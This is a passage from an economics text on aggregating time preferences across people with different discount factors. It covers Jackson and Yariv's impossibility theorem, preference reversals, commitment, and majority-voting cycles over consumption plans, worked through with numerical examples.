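Adding the couple's totals with equal weights arguably favours Patience. One unit of utility in every period for ever is worth 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2 to Constantine and 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 to Patience, so a permanent change in her utility counts two and a half times as much as the same change in his. Multiplying each person's total by 1 − δᵢ makes such a stream worth 1 to both.

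This is equivalent to changing the weights from ½ and ½ to 5/7 and 2/7. The couple's factor now starts at 0.586 instead of 0.65, and they take the 10 unless it is at least three periods away. Rescaling can delay a particular reversal, but it can't remove the present bias, because Proposition 1 applies to every set of positive weights and the factor still rises towards 0.8.

In the evenly spread population, rescaling changes the discount function from 1/(1 + t) to 2/((1 + t)(2 + t)). The new weights add up to 2, which has the practical advantage that the planner assigns a finite value to a constant positive utility that lasts forever. Without rescaling, that value is infinite because the weights 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on add up to infinity.

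### People who are not exponential discounters

Proposition 1 assumes that each person's preferences are stationary. Anchugina and colleagues ask what happens when the members' own discount rates fall with delay. They treat time as continuous and measure impatience at delay t by the rate r(t) = −D′(t)/D(t). Impatience is decreasing if this rate never rises, and strictly decreasing if it keeps falling. They show that strictly decreasing impatience is equivalent to present bias as Jackson and Yariv defined it in 2014, which requires a possible reversal from every starting date. The definition above requires one only from the present. Quasi-hyperbolic discounting meets only this weaker definition, because its rate is constant after the first period.

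The group's rate at any delay is an average of the members' rates, using the same shares as before. Differentiating it gives

r′ = (average of the members' r′ᵢ) − (variance of the members' rᵢ).

So the group's rate falls both because the members' own rates fall and because influence moves towards members with lower rates. Exponential discounters have constant rates, so the average change is zero and only the variance matters, which gives Jackson and Yariv's result. If some members grow more impatient with delay, the two terms can have opposite signs, and the group's rate can rise, fall or stay level.

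Anchugina and colleagues also show that if we can rank the members by how strongly their impatience decreases, the group's impatience decreases strictly more than that of the member whose impatience decreases least. It does not necessarily decrease more than every member's.

If everyone discounts hyperbolically, the most patient member no longer dominates completely at long delays. Suppose two people have discount functions 1/(1 + t) and 1/(1 + 4t) and equal weights. At long delays the first function is about four times the second, so the more patient person's share of the total settles at 80 per cent. The average then behaves like 1/(1 + 1.6t), where 1.6 is the harmonic mean of 1 and 4.

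### What a planner can do about a foreseen reversal

If the planner's preferences are time-invariant, a preference reversal leads the planner to abandon the original plan. Suppose Constantine and Patience can cash in an investment once, and each would receive 6.6 units now, 10 next period or 15 the period after. Now, these options are worth 13.2, 13 and 13.35 to the couple, so the best plan is to wait for the 15. But next period, taking the 10 will be worth 20 and waiting for the 15 will be worth 19.5, so they will take the 10.

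A couple who can commit will lock the investment away and get the 15. A naive couple, who expect to keep to their plan, will wait and then cash in for 10, which is the worst option from today's point of view. A couple who foresee this but can't commit will treat their later selves as other players in a game. They know that waiting would get them the 10, worth 13 today, so they cash in at once, which is worth 13.2.

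Commitment favours Patience over Constantine. Both value the immediate 6.6 at 6.6, but Patience values the 15 at 9.6 and Constantine values it at only 3.75. Locking the investment away therefore gives Patience her favourite option and Constantine his least favourite. He has good reason to oppose it, even though it maximises the sum of their utilities. A person with a self-control problem can hope to be grateful later for having committed, but Constantine has no such prospect in this example.

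A government faces the further problem that voters must choose the commitment. Lizzeri and Yariv (2017), in *Collective Self-Control*, study an economy with time-inconsistent voters. They find that if voters decide together only on the timing of consumption, their decisions provide no commitment. Welfare is highest under either full centralisation or laissez-faire.

Cao, Guan and colleagues (2026) study a firm whose shareholders have different discount rates in *Equilibrium singular dividend control under ambiguity aggregation of heterogeneous discount rates*. The firm's reserves grow on average but fluctuate, and it closes if they run out. A planner decides when to pay dividends, which shareholders want soon, and when to keep the money as protection against ruin. Adding up the shareholders' expected discounted dividends makes the planner time-inconsistent, so the planner looks for an equilibrium,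 meaning a rule that no later planner will want to abandon, even briefly, provided that everyone afterwards follows it. The rule here is a barrier, under which the firm pays out any reserves above a certain level and otherwise pays nothing. When the growth and volatility of reserves are constant, exactly one barrier is an equilibrium.

In their numerical example, shareholders have discount rates of 3 or 7 per cent, and average earnings are 0.1 per year. If half the shareholders have each rate, the equilibrium barrier is about 0.88, or nearly nine years' earnings. It would be about 0.70 if all the shareholders were impatient and 1.05 if all were patient. A single shareholder with a discount rate of about 4.5 per cent would also choose 0.88, so the group again acts more patiently than its average member, whose rate is 5 per cent.

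The planner can also give extra weight to the impatient shareholders, who value the dividends least. This lowers the barrier, and if the extra weight is large enough, the group acts less patiently than its average member. Under some weightings, including those based on logarithms or powers, no barrier is an equilibrium, so even a planner with foresight may not have a simple rule to follow.

### Mistaking a mixed population for one inconsistent person

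Economists often estimate time preferences by fitting a model of a single representative person to data from many people. Suppose half of a population discounts like Constantine and half like Patience, and a researcher asks everyone how much a unit of utility is worth to them at various delays. The average answer is 0.65 for one period, 0.445 for two and 0.054 for ten. If one person had given these answers, their average discount factor per period would be 0.65 over one period, 0.667 over two and 0.747 over ten. The researcher would conclude that the typical person is present-biased, although nobody in the population is.

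The mistake is to treat the average of δᵗ as the average δ raised to the power t. Jackson and Yariv point out that a population of identical quasi-hyperbolic discounters would produce a similar pattern, so distinguishing it from a mixed population of Constantines and Patiences requires observing the same people's choices at different delays. In the mixed population, every Constantine takes the 10 and every Patience takes the 15, whether the earlier reward is immediate or postponed, so nobody reverses their choice and half of them always wait.

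Jackson and Yariv also say that their result is consistent with subadditivity, Daniel Read's finding that people discount a delay more heavily when it is divided into shorter intervals. This link is doubtful because, if each interval starts where the last one ended, the averaged factors multiply to exactly the factor for the whole delay. For the couple, 0.65 × 0.685 = 0.445. Subadditivity therefore needs another explanation.

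If a household's savings records show present bias, an adviser might recommend a locked account to protect its members from their own impulses. But if the members are like Constantine and Patience, neither has such impulses, and the account would settle their disagreement about saving in Patience's favour.

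## Three periods and two discount factors: the impossibility theorem

Constantine and Patience could avoid their reversals by giving the decision to a planner with a constant discount factor. The obvious choice is 0.65, the average of his 0.5 and her 0.8. This planner ranks two rewards the same way after both are delayed by the same amount. But a planner with any constant factor other than 0.5 or 0.8, including 0.65, sometimes rejects a plan that both partners prefer.

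### A change that both partners want

Suppose the couple expect 200 units of utility in each of three periods. They can change these amounts by +41.25, −130 and +100, which would give them 241.25, 70 and 300.

| | Weights | Flat plan | New plan | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constantine | 1, 0.5, 0.25 | 350 | 351.25 | +1.25 |
| Patience | 1, 0.8, 0.64 | 488 | 489.25 | +1.25 |
| Planner | 1, 0.65, 0.4225 | 414.5 | 413.5 | −1 |

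The change combines two trades. In one, the couple give up 65 units in the second period for 41.25 in the first. In the other, they give up another 65 units in the second period for 100 in the third.

| | 65 units for 41.25 earlier | 65 units for 100 later | Both trades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constantine | +8.75 | −7.5 | +1.25 |
| Patience | −10.75 | +12 | +1.25 |
| Planner | −1 | 0 | −1 |

Constantine wants to move utility forward and Patience wants to move it back. Each gains more from the trade they like than they lose from the other, so they both accept the two trades together. The planner's patience lies between theirs, so the planner has little to gain or lose from either trade, breaking even on the later one and losing 1 unit on the earlier one.

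To see where the numbers come from, write the value of the change to a type with discount factor δᵢ as

41.25 − 130δᵢ + 100δᵢ² = 100(δᵢ − 0.65)² − 1.

This quadratic is lowest at the planner's own factor, where it equals −1, and it is positive for anyone with a factor below 0.55 or above 0.75. A similar change exists for any planner whose factor δ differs from every type's. It alters utility in the three periods by δ² − g, −2δ and 1, where g is a small positive number, and is worth (δᵢ − δ)² − g to type i and −g to the planner. Every type gains if g is less than the square of the distance from δ to the nearest type's factor. Jackson and Yariv illustrate this with types whose factors are 0 and 1 and a planner who uses ½. Changes of +1, −6 and +6 then raise each type's discounted utility by 1 and lower the planner's by ½.

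If the planner is more patient than both partners, or less patient than both, two periods are enough for the planner to go against a preference they share. With a discount factor of 0.9, the planner would give up 17 units now for 20 next period, which are worth 18 to the planner. Patience values those 20 units at only 16 and Constantine at 10, so both would refuse. With a factor of 0.4, the planner would take 9 units now over 20 next period, although both partners would rather wait.

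### Jackson and Yariv's theorem

Jackson and Yariv prove the general result for a finite number of types who all share the same consumption stream. Consumption in each period lies between 0 and 1. Type i has a discount factor δᵢ strictly between 0 and 1 and an increasing, twice continuously differentiable instantaneous utility function uᵢ, which can differ across types. A profile lists everyone's discount factors and utility functions, and a collective utility function assigns to each profile a planner's utility V over streams. Jackson and Yariv require the collective utility function to satisfy unanimity, stationarity, separability and smoothness, which means that V is twice continuously differentiable.

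Theorem 2 in the 2011 version of their paper has two parts. If a collective utility function satisfies all four conditions, then for every profile there is a type i and an increasing, twice continuously differentiable function u such that the planner ranks streams by

Σ δᵢᵗu(cₜ).

The second part applies to profiles in which any types with the same discount factor also have the same instantaneous utility function, up to scale and an added constant. In such a profile, the planner is stationary, separable and unanimous if and only if the planner is dictatorial. The function u is then uᵢ, again up to scale and an added constant. Jackson and Yariv use "time consistent" to mean both stationary and separable. *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice* (Millner and Heal, 2018) disputes this usage.

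In the abstract of the published paper, Jackson and Yariv go slightly further than their theorem, writing that with any difference in time preferences, every efficient and non-dictatorial method must be time-inconsistent. But suppose Patience has a sister with the same discount factor of 0.8 and different tastes. A planner could use 0.8, average the sisters' instantaneous utilities and ignore Constantine. This planner meets all four conditions without following any one person. The conditions rule out taking account of two different degrees of patience.

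The theorem applies to one profile at a time, so the dictator can differ between profiles. For example, a planner could always follow the most patient person, or the person with the median discount factor. If Constantine became more patient than Patience, a planner who follows the most patient person would switch from her to him. In Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem, the dictator is the same person whatever everybody's preferences are, so the word "dictator" sounds harsher here than it needs to. Some groups might accept a planner who follows the median type, although majority voting does not produce one. But in any profile, such a planner ignores how much the other members stand to lose.

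The theorem also applies however the group arrives at its ranking, as long as some utility function V describes that ranking and satisfies the four conditions. Spouses might bargain, for example, or a committee might follow a set procedure.

The rule that maximises the lower of two people's totals passes the test when it makes the less patient one a dictator, as it did with Ruth and Omar. Suppose we try to make it fairer to Constantine and Patience by first rescaling their totals by 1 − δᵢ, as before. Consider a single reward of 10 units now and a steady 3 units in every period for ever:

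| | Constantine | Patience | Lower value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 units now | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 units in every period | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 10 units, one period later | 2.5 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 3 units in every period, starting one period later | 1.5 | 2.4 | 1.5 |

The planner prefers the steady stream at first, but prefers the single reward once both options start a period later. This rule respects unanimity and takes both partners into account, so it has to violate another condition, in this case stationarity. Strictly, the theorem doesn't cover this rule, because it requires smoothness and the minimum has a kink where the two totals are equal. The example also shows that the failure need not be present bias. Delay makes this planner choose the earlier reward, whereas present bias would have the opposite effect.

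### How the proof works

By Koopmans' theorem, a planner who meets the conditions ranks streams by Σ δᵗu(cₜ), for some factor δ and some function u. Since every type wants more consumption, unanimity requires u to be increasing. The rest of the proof shows that both δ and u must belong to one of the types.

Suppose δ matches nobody's factor. Start from a stream with constant consumption x, and change consumption in three successive periods by

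ε(1 − γ), −2ε/δ and ε/δ²,

where ε and γ are small positive numbers. This is the earlier recipe, divided by δ² and applied to consumption instead of utility. When ε is small, each unit of extra consumption adds about uᵢ′(x) to type i's instantaneous utility in any of the three periods, because consumption starts at the same level in all of them. Type i therefore gains about

εuᵢ′(x)[(1 − δᵢ/δ)² − γ],

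and the planner loses about γεu′(x). If γ is small enough, every type gains, which contradicts unanimity. Differences in taste do not interfere, because each utility function contributes only a positive multiplier. The approximation errors are proportional to ε², so they become negligible as ε shrinks.

This leaves a planner who adopts one type's discount factor but not that type's tastes. Suppose the planner uses Patience's 0.8, and the couple will consume much more in the fourth period than in the first three. We can choose units so that, before discounting, an extra cent in any period gives Constantine and the planner one unit of utility each. It gives Patience one unit in any of the first three periods, but only half a unit in the fourth.

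| Change in cents over four periods | Constantine | Patience | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| +16, −40, +25, 0 | +2.25 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 0, +12, −24 | 0 | +1.54 | −4.61 |
| Total: +16, −40, +37, −24 | +2.25 | +1.54 | −4.61 |

The first row has zero value for anyone with a discount factor of 0.8, because the quadratic is zero there, and positive value for everyone else. The second row uses the difference in taste between Patience and the planner. Both partners want the combined change, but the planner rejects it. In general, we can shrink the second change until any losses it causes to types with other discount factors are smaller than their gains from the first.

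Jackson and Yariv's version uses five periods, and they suggest that three might be enough. The example needs only four periods, and the same construction works for any number of types.

### A shorter proof from the weighted sum

If the options include lotteries and everybody maximises expected utility, Harsanyi's theorem shortens the argument. Feng and Ke (2018), in *Social Discounting and Intergenerational Pareto*, sketch it for two people with the same instantaneous utility function. The planner must give the first person some weight ω and the second 1 − ω. For the planner's discount factor to be constant, the weights on utility one and two periods ahead must satisfy

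ωδ₁ + (1 − ω)δ₂ = δ and ωδ₁² + (1 − ω)δ₂² = δ².

So the weighted mean of the discount factors is δ, and the weighted mean of their squares is δ². Their weighted variance is the mean of their squares minus the square of their mean, which is δ² − δ² = 0. Everyone with a positive weight must therefore have the same discount factor. The argument is the same for any number of people.

For Constantine and Patience with equal weights, the mean of the squared discount factors is 0.445 and the square of the mean is 0.4225. The difference of 0.0225 explains the size of the conflict over the three-period plan. The plan adds 100 units in the third period, so the partners value it on average 100 × 0.0225 = 2.25 more than the planner does, which is the gap between their gain of 1.25 and the planner's loss of 1.

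When people have different utility functions, we have to compare functions instead of numbers. If we vary consumption c in one period and hold the rest fixed, the planner's weighted sum gives

- now: u(c) = Σ wᵢuᵢ(c) + constant;
- one period ahead: δu(c) = Σ wᵢδᵢuᵢ(c) + constant;
- two periods ahead: δ²u(c) = Σ wᵢδᵢ²uᵢ(c) + constant.

Multiply the equation for now by δ² and the equation for one period ahead by −2δ, then add both to the last one. The left side becomes δ²u − 2δ²u + δ²u = 0. The right side becomes

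Σ wᵢ(δᵢ − δ)²uᵢ(c) + constant,

so the sum cannot change with c. But every uᵢ increases with c and no weight is negative, so the sum would rise with c if any of its coefficients were positive. Every coefficient wᵢ(δᵢ − δ)² must be zero, which means that only people whose factor is δ have any weight. If all the discount factors differ, there is one such person, and the equation for now shows that the planner shares that person's tastes as well. With lotteries, then, three periods are enough for the whole theorem.

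Unlike Jackson and Yariv's proof, this one requires lotteries to obtain the weighted sum, but it doesn't need their assumption that utility functions are smooth. Feng and Ke also allow consumption to consist of many goods. They state their version for generic discount factors, meaning all lists of factors except a negligible set, such as lists with two equal factors.

The last step relies on everybody wanting more consumption. Suppose three people have discount factors of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, and the third dislikes exactly what the others enjoy. If a planner gives them weights of 0.375, 0.75 and 0.125, the net weight on the others' enjoyment is 1 now, 0.6 after one period and 0.36 after two. These weights fit a constant factor of 0.6, which none of the three people has. The pattern fails in the next period, when the net weight is 0.213 and a constant factor would require 0.216. If there are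 more periods than people and all the people's factors differ, a constant factor that nobody has cannot fit every period, whatever their tastes.

### When each person has their own consumption

The conflict needs only two periods if Constantine and Patience consume separately. Suppose a planner who gives them equal weight can provide 12 units of utility to Constantine or 10 to Patience. If the benefit is immediate, the planner chooses Constantine. If it comes one period later, his 12 units are worth 6 and her 10 are worth 8, so the planner chooses Patience. Delaying both options by one period reverses the ranking. Giving Constantine a larger weight would only postpone the reversal.

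Zuber's theorem in *The aggregation of preferences* covers this case without assuming that people discount exponentially. It assumes that the planner respects the Pareto condition, is time-consistent and is history-independent, meaning that past consumption does not affect the ranking of future streams. Together, these requirements imply that each person's utility is additive over time and that the planner's is a weighted sum of those utilities. If Ruth's enjoyment of restaurant meals depends on how often she ate out last year, for example, a planner who respects her preferences about next year has to take last year into account, which violates history-independence.

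If the planner's preferences are also stationary, everyone must have the same constant discount rate. Zuber (2011), in *Can Social Preferences be both Stationary and Paretian?*, reaches a similar conclusion from stationarity and the Pareto condition. The planner must then be a discounted utilitarian, who adds up people's utilities and discounts the total at their shared rate. Zuber thinks real preferences are unlikely to meet these conditions.

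Unlike in Jackson and Yariv's result, dictatorship is not an exception here. Equal discount rates are necessary only under the stricter Pareto condition that Pakhnin states, which requires the planner to side with Constantine whenever he cares about a choice and Patience does not. With private consumption, any change to Constantine's consumption alone is such a choice.

The impossibility is harder to prove when consumption is common, because nobody can change one person's stream without changing everyone else's. Jackson and Yariv point out that a version of Zuber's theorem follows from theirs, but not the other way round. Streams in which everybody consumes the same amount are among those available when consumption is private, so if no satisfactory planner exists for these streams, none exists for the larger set.

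### A compromise that never changes

In the last week of his life, aged 95, Kenneth Arrow told the economist Paul Milgrom that if he had time, his last theorem would be about environmental policy. Milgrom (2024) worked out the model and proof of this impossibility theorem in *Kenneth Arrow's Last Theorem*. The theorem assumes only that the chosen policy is efficient, meaning that no alternative is better for someone and worse for nobody, and does not require a utility function for the planner.

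Suppose Constantine and Patience own a forest that recovers fully after each period, however much they cut. They can log it heavily, moderately or lightly. Heavy logging gives him 10 units of utility and her none, light logging does the reverse, and moderate logging gives them 6 each. Moderate logging for ever looks like a fair compromise, but both would do better with a plan that changes:

| Plan | Constantine | Patience |
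|---|---|---|
| Moderate logging for ever | 12 | 30 |
| Heavy, then moderate, then light for ever | 13 | 36.8 |

He gets his way early, when he cares most, and she gets her way from then on, when the outcome matters little to him. Any permanent compromise gives up the gains from this trade.

In Milgrom's model, each action determines the probabilities of the environment's next state. A policy specifies an action for each state, regardless of the date. Milgrom assumes that any state can follow any other, so that the state can't be used to track the date. If no two people have the same discount factor, an efficient policy must be one person's favourite in every state.

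The proof starts from the fact that an efficient policy maximises some weighted sum of people's utilities. One period later, the rest of the plan must maximise the same sum with each person's weight multiplied by their discount factor. After many periods, nearly all the weight belongs to the most patient person who started with any. A policy that doesn't depend on the date must be optimal for these later weights too, so it must be that person's favourite from the start.

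The argument works only if we compare a policy with plans that can change over time. Milgrom's formal definition compares it only with other policies that ignore the date and with lotteries between them. By that definition, moderate logging for ever is efficient, because heavy logging is worse for Patience, light logging is worse for Constantine, and a fair coin toss between heavy and light gives each of them an average of only 5 units per period. The theorem therefore needs a wider definition than the one in the paper. The proof implicitly uses this wider definition in the step where the plan is reconsidered after one period.

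Arrow believed that the date should be irrelevant to an environmental policy that begins today. In the forest example, this belief seems to have a drawback when people differ in patience, because both owners would give it up.

### Where the impossibility stops

Differences in taste alone do not cause the impossibility. If everybody has the same discount factor δ, a planner can average their instantaneous utilities in each period and discount the average by δ. This planner satisfies all four of Jackson and Yariv's conditions and takes everyone into account.

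The impossibility returns with even a tiny difference in patience, but the conflict is then small, and the group loses very little by using a constant factor. If the partners' factors were 0.80 and 0.81 and the planner used 0.805, the three-period recipe could make each partner better off by at most 0.0025 units for every 100 units it added in the third period.

The impossibility also depends on which plans are available. Suppose all types share one utility function, and replacing one stream with another changes utility by d₀, d₁, d₂, … in successive periods. The replacement is worth d₀ + d₁δ + d₂δ² + … to someone with discount factor δ. If Constantine and Patience want the replacement but a planner with a discount factor between theirs rejects it, this polynomial is positive at 0.5, negative at the planner's factor and positive again at 0.8, so it has at least two positive roots. Descartes'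 rule of signs limits the number of positive roots to the number of sign changes in the coefficients. The replacement must therefore switch between gains and losses at least twice, as +41.25, −130 and +100 do.

If every available choice involves at most one switch, a planner can use any factor between the lowest and the highest in the group without violating unanimity. Jackson and Yariv identify essentially this condition, that any two available streams differ only by shifting consumption in one direction. It covers two of their special cases:

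- With only two periods, there is no room for a second switch. The planner with a factor of 0.65 gives the two periods weights of 1 and 0.65, which are exactly the average of the partners' weights.
- With single dated rewards, each choice exchanges one amount at one date for another amount at another date. The planner with a factor of 0.65 values 15 units next period at 9.75, and so prefers 10 units now. The planner makes the same choice however far both rewards recede, whereas the couple who add their utilities reverse theirs.

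Aggregation can fail even with two periods when people's tastes differ and the options include lotteries. Combining the equations for now and one period ahead gives Σ wᵢ(δᵢ − δ)uᵢ(c) = constant. With two people, both weights can be positive only if the utility functions are the same apart from scale and a constant. Otherwise the planner must follow one person's preferences.

Many public projects involve two switches. A mine or a nuclear power station costs money to build, brings in revenue for some time and then has to be cleaned up. Suppose such a project changes the couple's utility by −41.25, +130 and −100 over three periods. Constantine objects to the cost of building it and Patience to the cost of cleaning it up. Each would lose 1.25 units. The planner with the average discount factor would gain 1 unit and would build it.

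## Three voters and a majority cycle

A planner who always follows the person with the median discount factor meets all of Jackson and Yariv's conditions, and majority voting seems a natural way to put that person in charge. Kenneth May proved in 1952 that with two options, majority rule is the only method that treats voters alike, treats the options alike and responds when a voter changes sides. By the median voter theorem, if the options lie on a line, as tax rates do, and each voter likes options less the further they are from a favourite in either direction, the median voter's favourite beats every other option.

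Consumption streams cannot be arranged along a single line the way discount factors can, so the voter with the median discount factor can lose a majority vote. Suppose Constantine and Patience, with factors of 0.5 and 0.8, take in a lodger whose factor is 0.65. The three vote on whether to replace 200 units of utility in each of three periods with 241.25, 70 and 300. The lodger votes against the change, as would the planner with the average factor, but Constantine and Patience both vote for it, and it passes.

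### A cycle over three plans

A vote over streams may not even produce a consistent ranking. In an example by Jackson and Yariv, three voters have discount factors of 0, ½ and 1, and each unit of consumption gives them one unit of utility. Call them Ana, Ben and Cleo. They choose between a level plan (x, x, x), a late plan (x + ε, x − 6ε, x + 6ε) and an early plan (x + 2ε, x − 6ε, x + 3ε), where ε is positive. If x is 100 and ε is 10, the plans are worth the following amounts to them:

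| Plan | Consumption | Ana (0) | Ben (½) | Cleo (1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level | 100, 100, 100 | 100 | 175 | 300 |
| Late | 110, 40, 160 | 110 | 170 | 310 |
| Early | 120, 40, 130 | 120 | 172.5 | 290 |

Ana and Ben prefer the early plan to the late one. Ana and Cleo prefer the late plan to the level one. But Ben and Cleo prefer the level plan to the early one, so the majority's ranking is intransitive, meaning that it runs in a circle. If the group votes on two of the plans and then votes between the winner and the third, the third always wins.

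Jackson and Yariv attribute the cycle to differences in what the voters care about. Ana cares only about immediate consumption, Cleo about total consumption, and Ben about how consumption is spread over the periods. The same three plans produce a cycle for any three voters with one discount factor below 0.21, one between 0.43 and 0.57, and one above 0.79, so the extreme discount factors are not essential.

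If the voters were motives within one person, that person's choices could form a cycle too. Jackson and Yariv mention an experiment in which some grey jays made intransitive choices among one, two and three raisins placed at different distances along a tube. This is only an analogy, since distance involves effort and danger for a jay as well as delay.

### Setting one group against the rest

Jackson and Yariv prove that majority rule over unrestricted streams is intransitive if there are at least three voters, they all have the same continuous and strictly increasing instantaneous utility function, and no majority shares a discount factor. If a majority shared one, its members would always agree and win every vote.

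The proof uses the fact that the sequences 1, δ, δ², … for different discount factors are linearly independent, which means that none of them is a weighted sum of the others. We can therefore choose separately how much a change is worth to each voter. For Ana, Ben and Cleo, changing utility by

p, 4q − 3p − r and 2p − 4q + 2r

in the three periods is worth exactly p to Ana, q to Ben and r to Cleo. This recipe allows us to write three proposals, each of which harms one voter and benefits the other two:

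| Proposal | Change in utility | Ana | Ben | Cleo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | −3, +12, −8 | −3 | +1 | +1 |
| Second | +1, −16, +16 | +1 | −3 | +1 |
| Third | +1, +4, −8 | +1 | +1 | −3 |
| Total | −1, 0, 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Each proposal passes by two votes to one, but together they waste a unit of utility in the first period and leave everyone worse off. If each loser loses 2 units instead of 3, the three changes bring the voters back to the plan they started with.

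With more voters, we can write a proposal for each discount factor that harms the people with that factor and benefits everyone else. This is possible because the value of a change is a polynomial in δ, and a polynomial with enough coefficients can take any values we choose at a given list of points. In their proof, Jackson and Yariv divide the voters into three blocs, any two of which form a majority. Four voters with four different factors can't be divided this way, but using one proposal per factor still works.

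An even split is an exception unless we count exactly half of the voters as a majority. If two of four voters have one discount factor and the other two have another, a plan wins only when all four prefer it, and unanimous preferences cannot form a cycle.

The number of periods limits which coalitions can form. Over three periods, the value of a change to a voter is a quadratic function of δ, which switches sign at most twice. The most and least patient voters can therefore vote together against those in the middle, but more complicated coalitions require more periods.

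Kenneth Arrow proved that with three or more options, no non-dictatorial rule can always produce a consistent ranking if it must handle every possible set of preferences, respect unanimity and rank each pair of options only by how people rank that pair. Majority rule fails to produce a consistent ranking even for Jackson and Yariv's voters, whose preferences vary far less than Arrow's theorem allows, since they all use the same formula and differ in a single number. Richard McKelvey's *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (1979) shows that if no two people's preferences coincide locally, a well-chosen series of pairwise votes can generally lead to almost any option, even one that is worse for everybody.

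### Other voting rules

Requiring a larger majority does not solve the problem. If a hundred voters all have different discount factors and there are enough periods, each proposal in the cycle can pass by 99 votes to one. Pakhnin cites a similar result by De Donder and colleagues. When people vote on options with two or more dimensions, almost any proposal has a feasible alternative that all voters but one prefer.

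The published version of Jackson and Yariv's paper extends the result to non-dictatorial voting methods in general. Jackson and Yariv set out the conditions in a 2012 presentation. The rule must decide between two streams using only information about who prefers which, but it may give some people more votes than others or favour the status quo. It must never side with one person against everyone else. It must also respect unanimity, as their 2011 version says, because a rule that declared every pair of streams tied would be transitive. If all the voters share a strictly concave utility function, so that extra consumption matters less to people who already have a lot, any such rule is intransitive for some sets of discount factors.

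A group's preferences can be intransitive without a cycle of victories. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo adopt a change only if all three want it, and regard any other pair of plans as tied. Each of the three proposals above then produces a plan that ties with the previous one, but all three people prefer the original plan to the final one. A group with this rule would avoid cycles, but it would have to keep its existing plan whenever anyone objected to a change.

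### Sharing out a fixed amount

The problem remains even if the voters, who could so far choose any stream, have a fixed budget. Suppose the three have 175 units to consume over three periods, with no interest, and their instantaneous utility is the logarithm of consumption. Let Ana's discount factor be 0.1 instead of 0, so she cares a little about later periods. Ben's favourite plan is 100, 50 and 25, because with logarithmic utility he spreads consumption in proportion to his weights of 1, ½ and ¼.

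Ana and Cleo can defeat this plan by voting for 101, 48 and 26. Ana prefers the new plan because it gives more immediately. Cleo adds up the logarithms of the three amounts, so she prefers whichever plan has the larger product, and the change raises the product from 125,000 to 126,048. Ben loses very little, because small changes to his best plan hardly affect him.

Any other plan also loses to some alternative plan. As Pakhnin shows in a similar example, if a plan is not Ben's favourite, he wants to move a little consumption between two neighbouring periods. Ana agrees if he wants to move it earlier, and Cleo agrees if he wants to move it later, so two of the three voters prefer the change.

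Boylan and McKelvey (1995), in *Voting over economic plans*, find the same instability in an economy where people vote on how much to consume and invest. If voters can commit for at least three periods, for every feasible plan there is a small change that a majority prefers. They also look for the plans that are hardest to defeat, meaning those that minimize the largest possible vote against them. These plans produce a political business cycle, in which the economy fluctuates with the political timetable.

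### Options that differ in one direction

Cycles disappear if any two available streams differ only by shifting consumption in one direction in time. This is the same condition from Jackson and Yariv that lets a planner use an intermediate discount factor without violating unanimity. With a shared utility function, the difference between two such streams switches only once between gains and losses, so at most one discount factor makes a person indifferent. People with higher factors prefer the later stream, and people with lower factors prefer the earlier one. If the number of voters is odd and their factors all differ, the majority therefore ranks the streams as the median voter does.

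In the first example, the early and late plans meet this condition because the early plan offers 10 more units in the first period and 30 fewer in the third. Each differs from the level plan by two switches. A village that votes only on how much to put into a fund with a fixed payout date cannot have a cycle, but one might appear if the villagers could also vote on the date.

Pakhnin describes a procedure proposed by Nathaniel Beck in 1978, in which people vote only on one another's favourite plans. With the 175 units, these are:

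| | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's favourite | 157.7 | 15.8 | 1.6 |
| Ben's favourite | 100 | 50 | 25 |
| Cleo's favourite | 58.3 | 58.3 | 58.3 |

Any two of these plans differ by a shift in one direction, so Ben's plan wins. Cleo supports it against Ana's, and Ana supports it against Cleo's. But the procedure depends on everyone nominating their true favourite. If Ana nominated 101, 48 and 26 instead, her plan would beat both others.

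### Voting one period at a time

Boylan and McKelvey find that if voters cannot commit at all, they end up with the median voter's favourite plan. Each vote then concerns only current consumption, so the options again lie on a line, as the median voter theorem requires. The table shows how much each person would like to consume in each period.

| Period | Units left | Ana | Ben | Cleo | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
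| 1 | 175 | 157.7 | 100 | 58.3 | 100 |
| 2 | 75 | 68.2 | 50 | 37.5 | 50 |
| 3 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |

Ana and Cleo would still both prefer 101, 48 and 26, but they can no longer carry it out. After they consumed 101 units in the first period, 74 would be left, of which the plan allots 48 to the second. But Ana, who already has her extra unit, would now want 67. She would side with Ben, whose favourite amount is 49.3, leaving only 24.7 units for the third period. Cleo would then be worse off than under Ben's plan, so if she foresees this, she won't join Ana. Commitment would therefore let Ana and Cleo overturn Ben's plan, whereas it helped Constantine and Patience keep theirs.

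The vote must also be on the right quantity. If everyone takes the amounts consumed in later periods as fixed, only one amount is left for the present and there is nothing to vote on. Borissov, Pakhnin and Puppe (2017), in *On discounting and voting in a simple growth model*, avoid this by having people vote on the share of the remaining stock to consume. If voters differ only in their discount factors and correctly foresee later votes, the result is the median voter's favourite plan. A majority may still prefer some other plan for the whole future, but they never vote on whole plans.

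In *Political Competition in a Model of Economic Growth*, Boylan, Ledyard and McKelvey (1991) study elections between two candidates who care only about winning. According to Pakhnin, the candidates propose a level of consumption in each period, and their competition also leads to the median voter's plan.

In *Discounting by committee*, Millner and Heal (2018) compare this outcome with the result of adding up utilities. In their model, a new committee takes over a public asset at every moment and decides only on current consumption. Its members disagree about the discount rate, and the range of opinions is the same in every committee. If each committee maximises a weighted sum of its members' totals, it faces the same problem as Constantine and Patience and has to anticipate its successors' choices.

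Suppose three committee members favour rates of 1, 2 and 6 per cent and have equal weights. With logarithmic utility, a committee that adds up its members' utilities behaves like one person with a rate of 1.8 per cent, the harmonic mean of the three. A committee that votes behaves like its median member, whose rate is 2 per cent. The median member prefers the result of voting, and so does the member who favours 6 per cent, since 2 is closer to 6 than 1.8 is. Changing the weights cannot reverse the majority's preference. Whichever side of the median the rate from adding up utilities falls on, the median member and everyone on the other side prefer voting.

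## Twins who share an inheritance: keeping the plan by letting the weights change

Each committee in that model weighs its members afresh, but Millner and Heal also describe planners who do not. In their story, Ada and Bertha are identical twins, single, childless and equally wealthy. On their sixtieth birthday they learn that they will inherit the fortune of a distant cousin who died without a will. Ada is impatient, Bertha is patient, and a planner gives each of them half.

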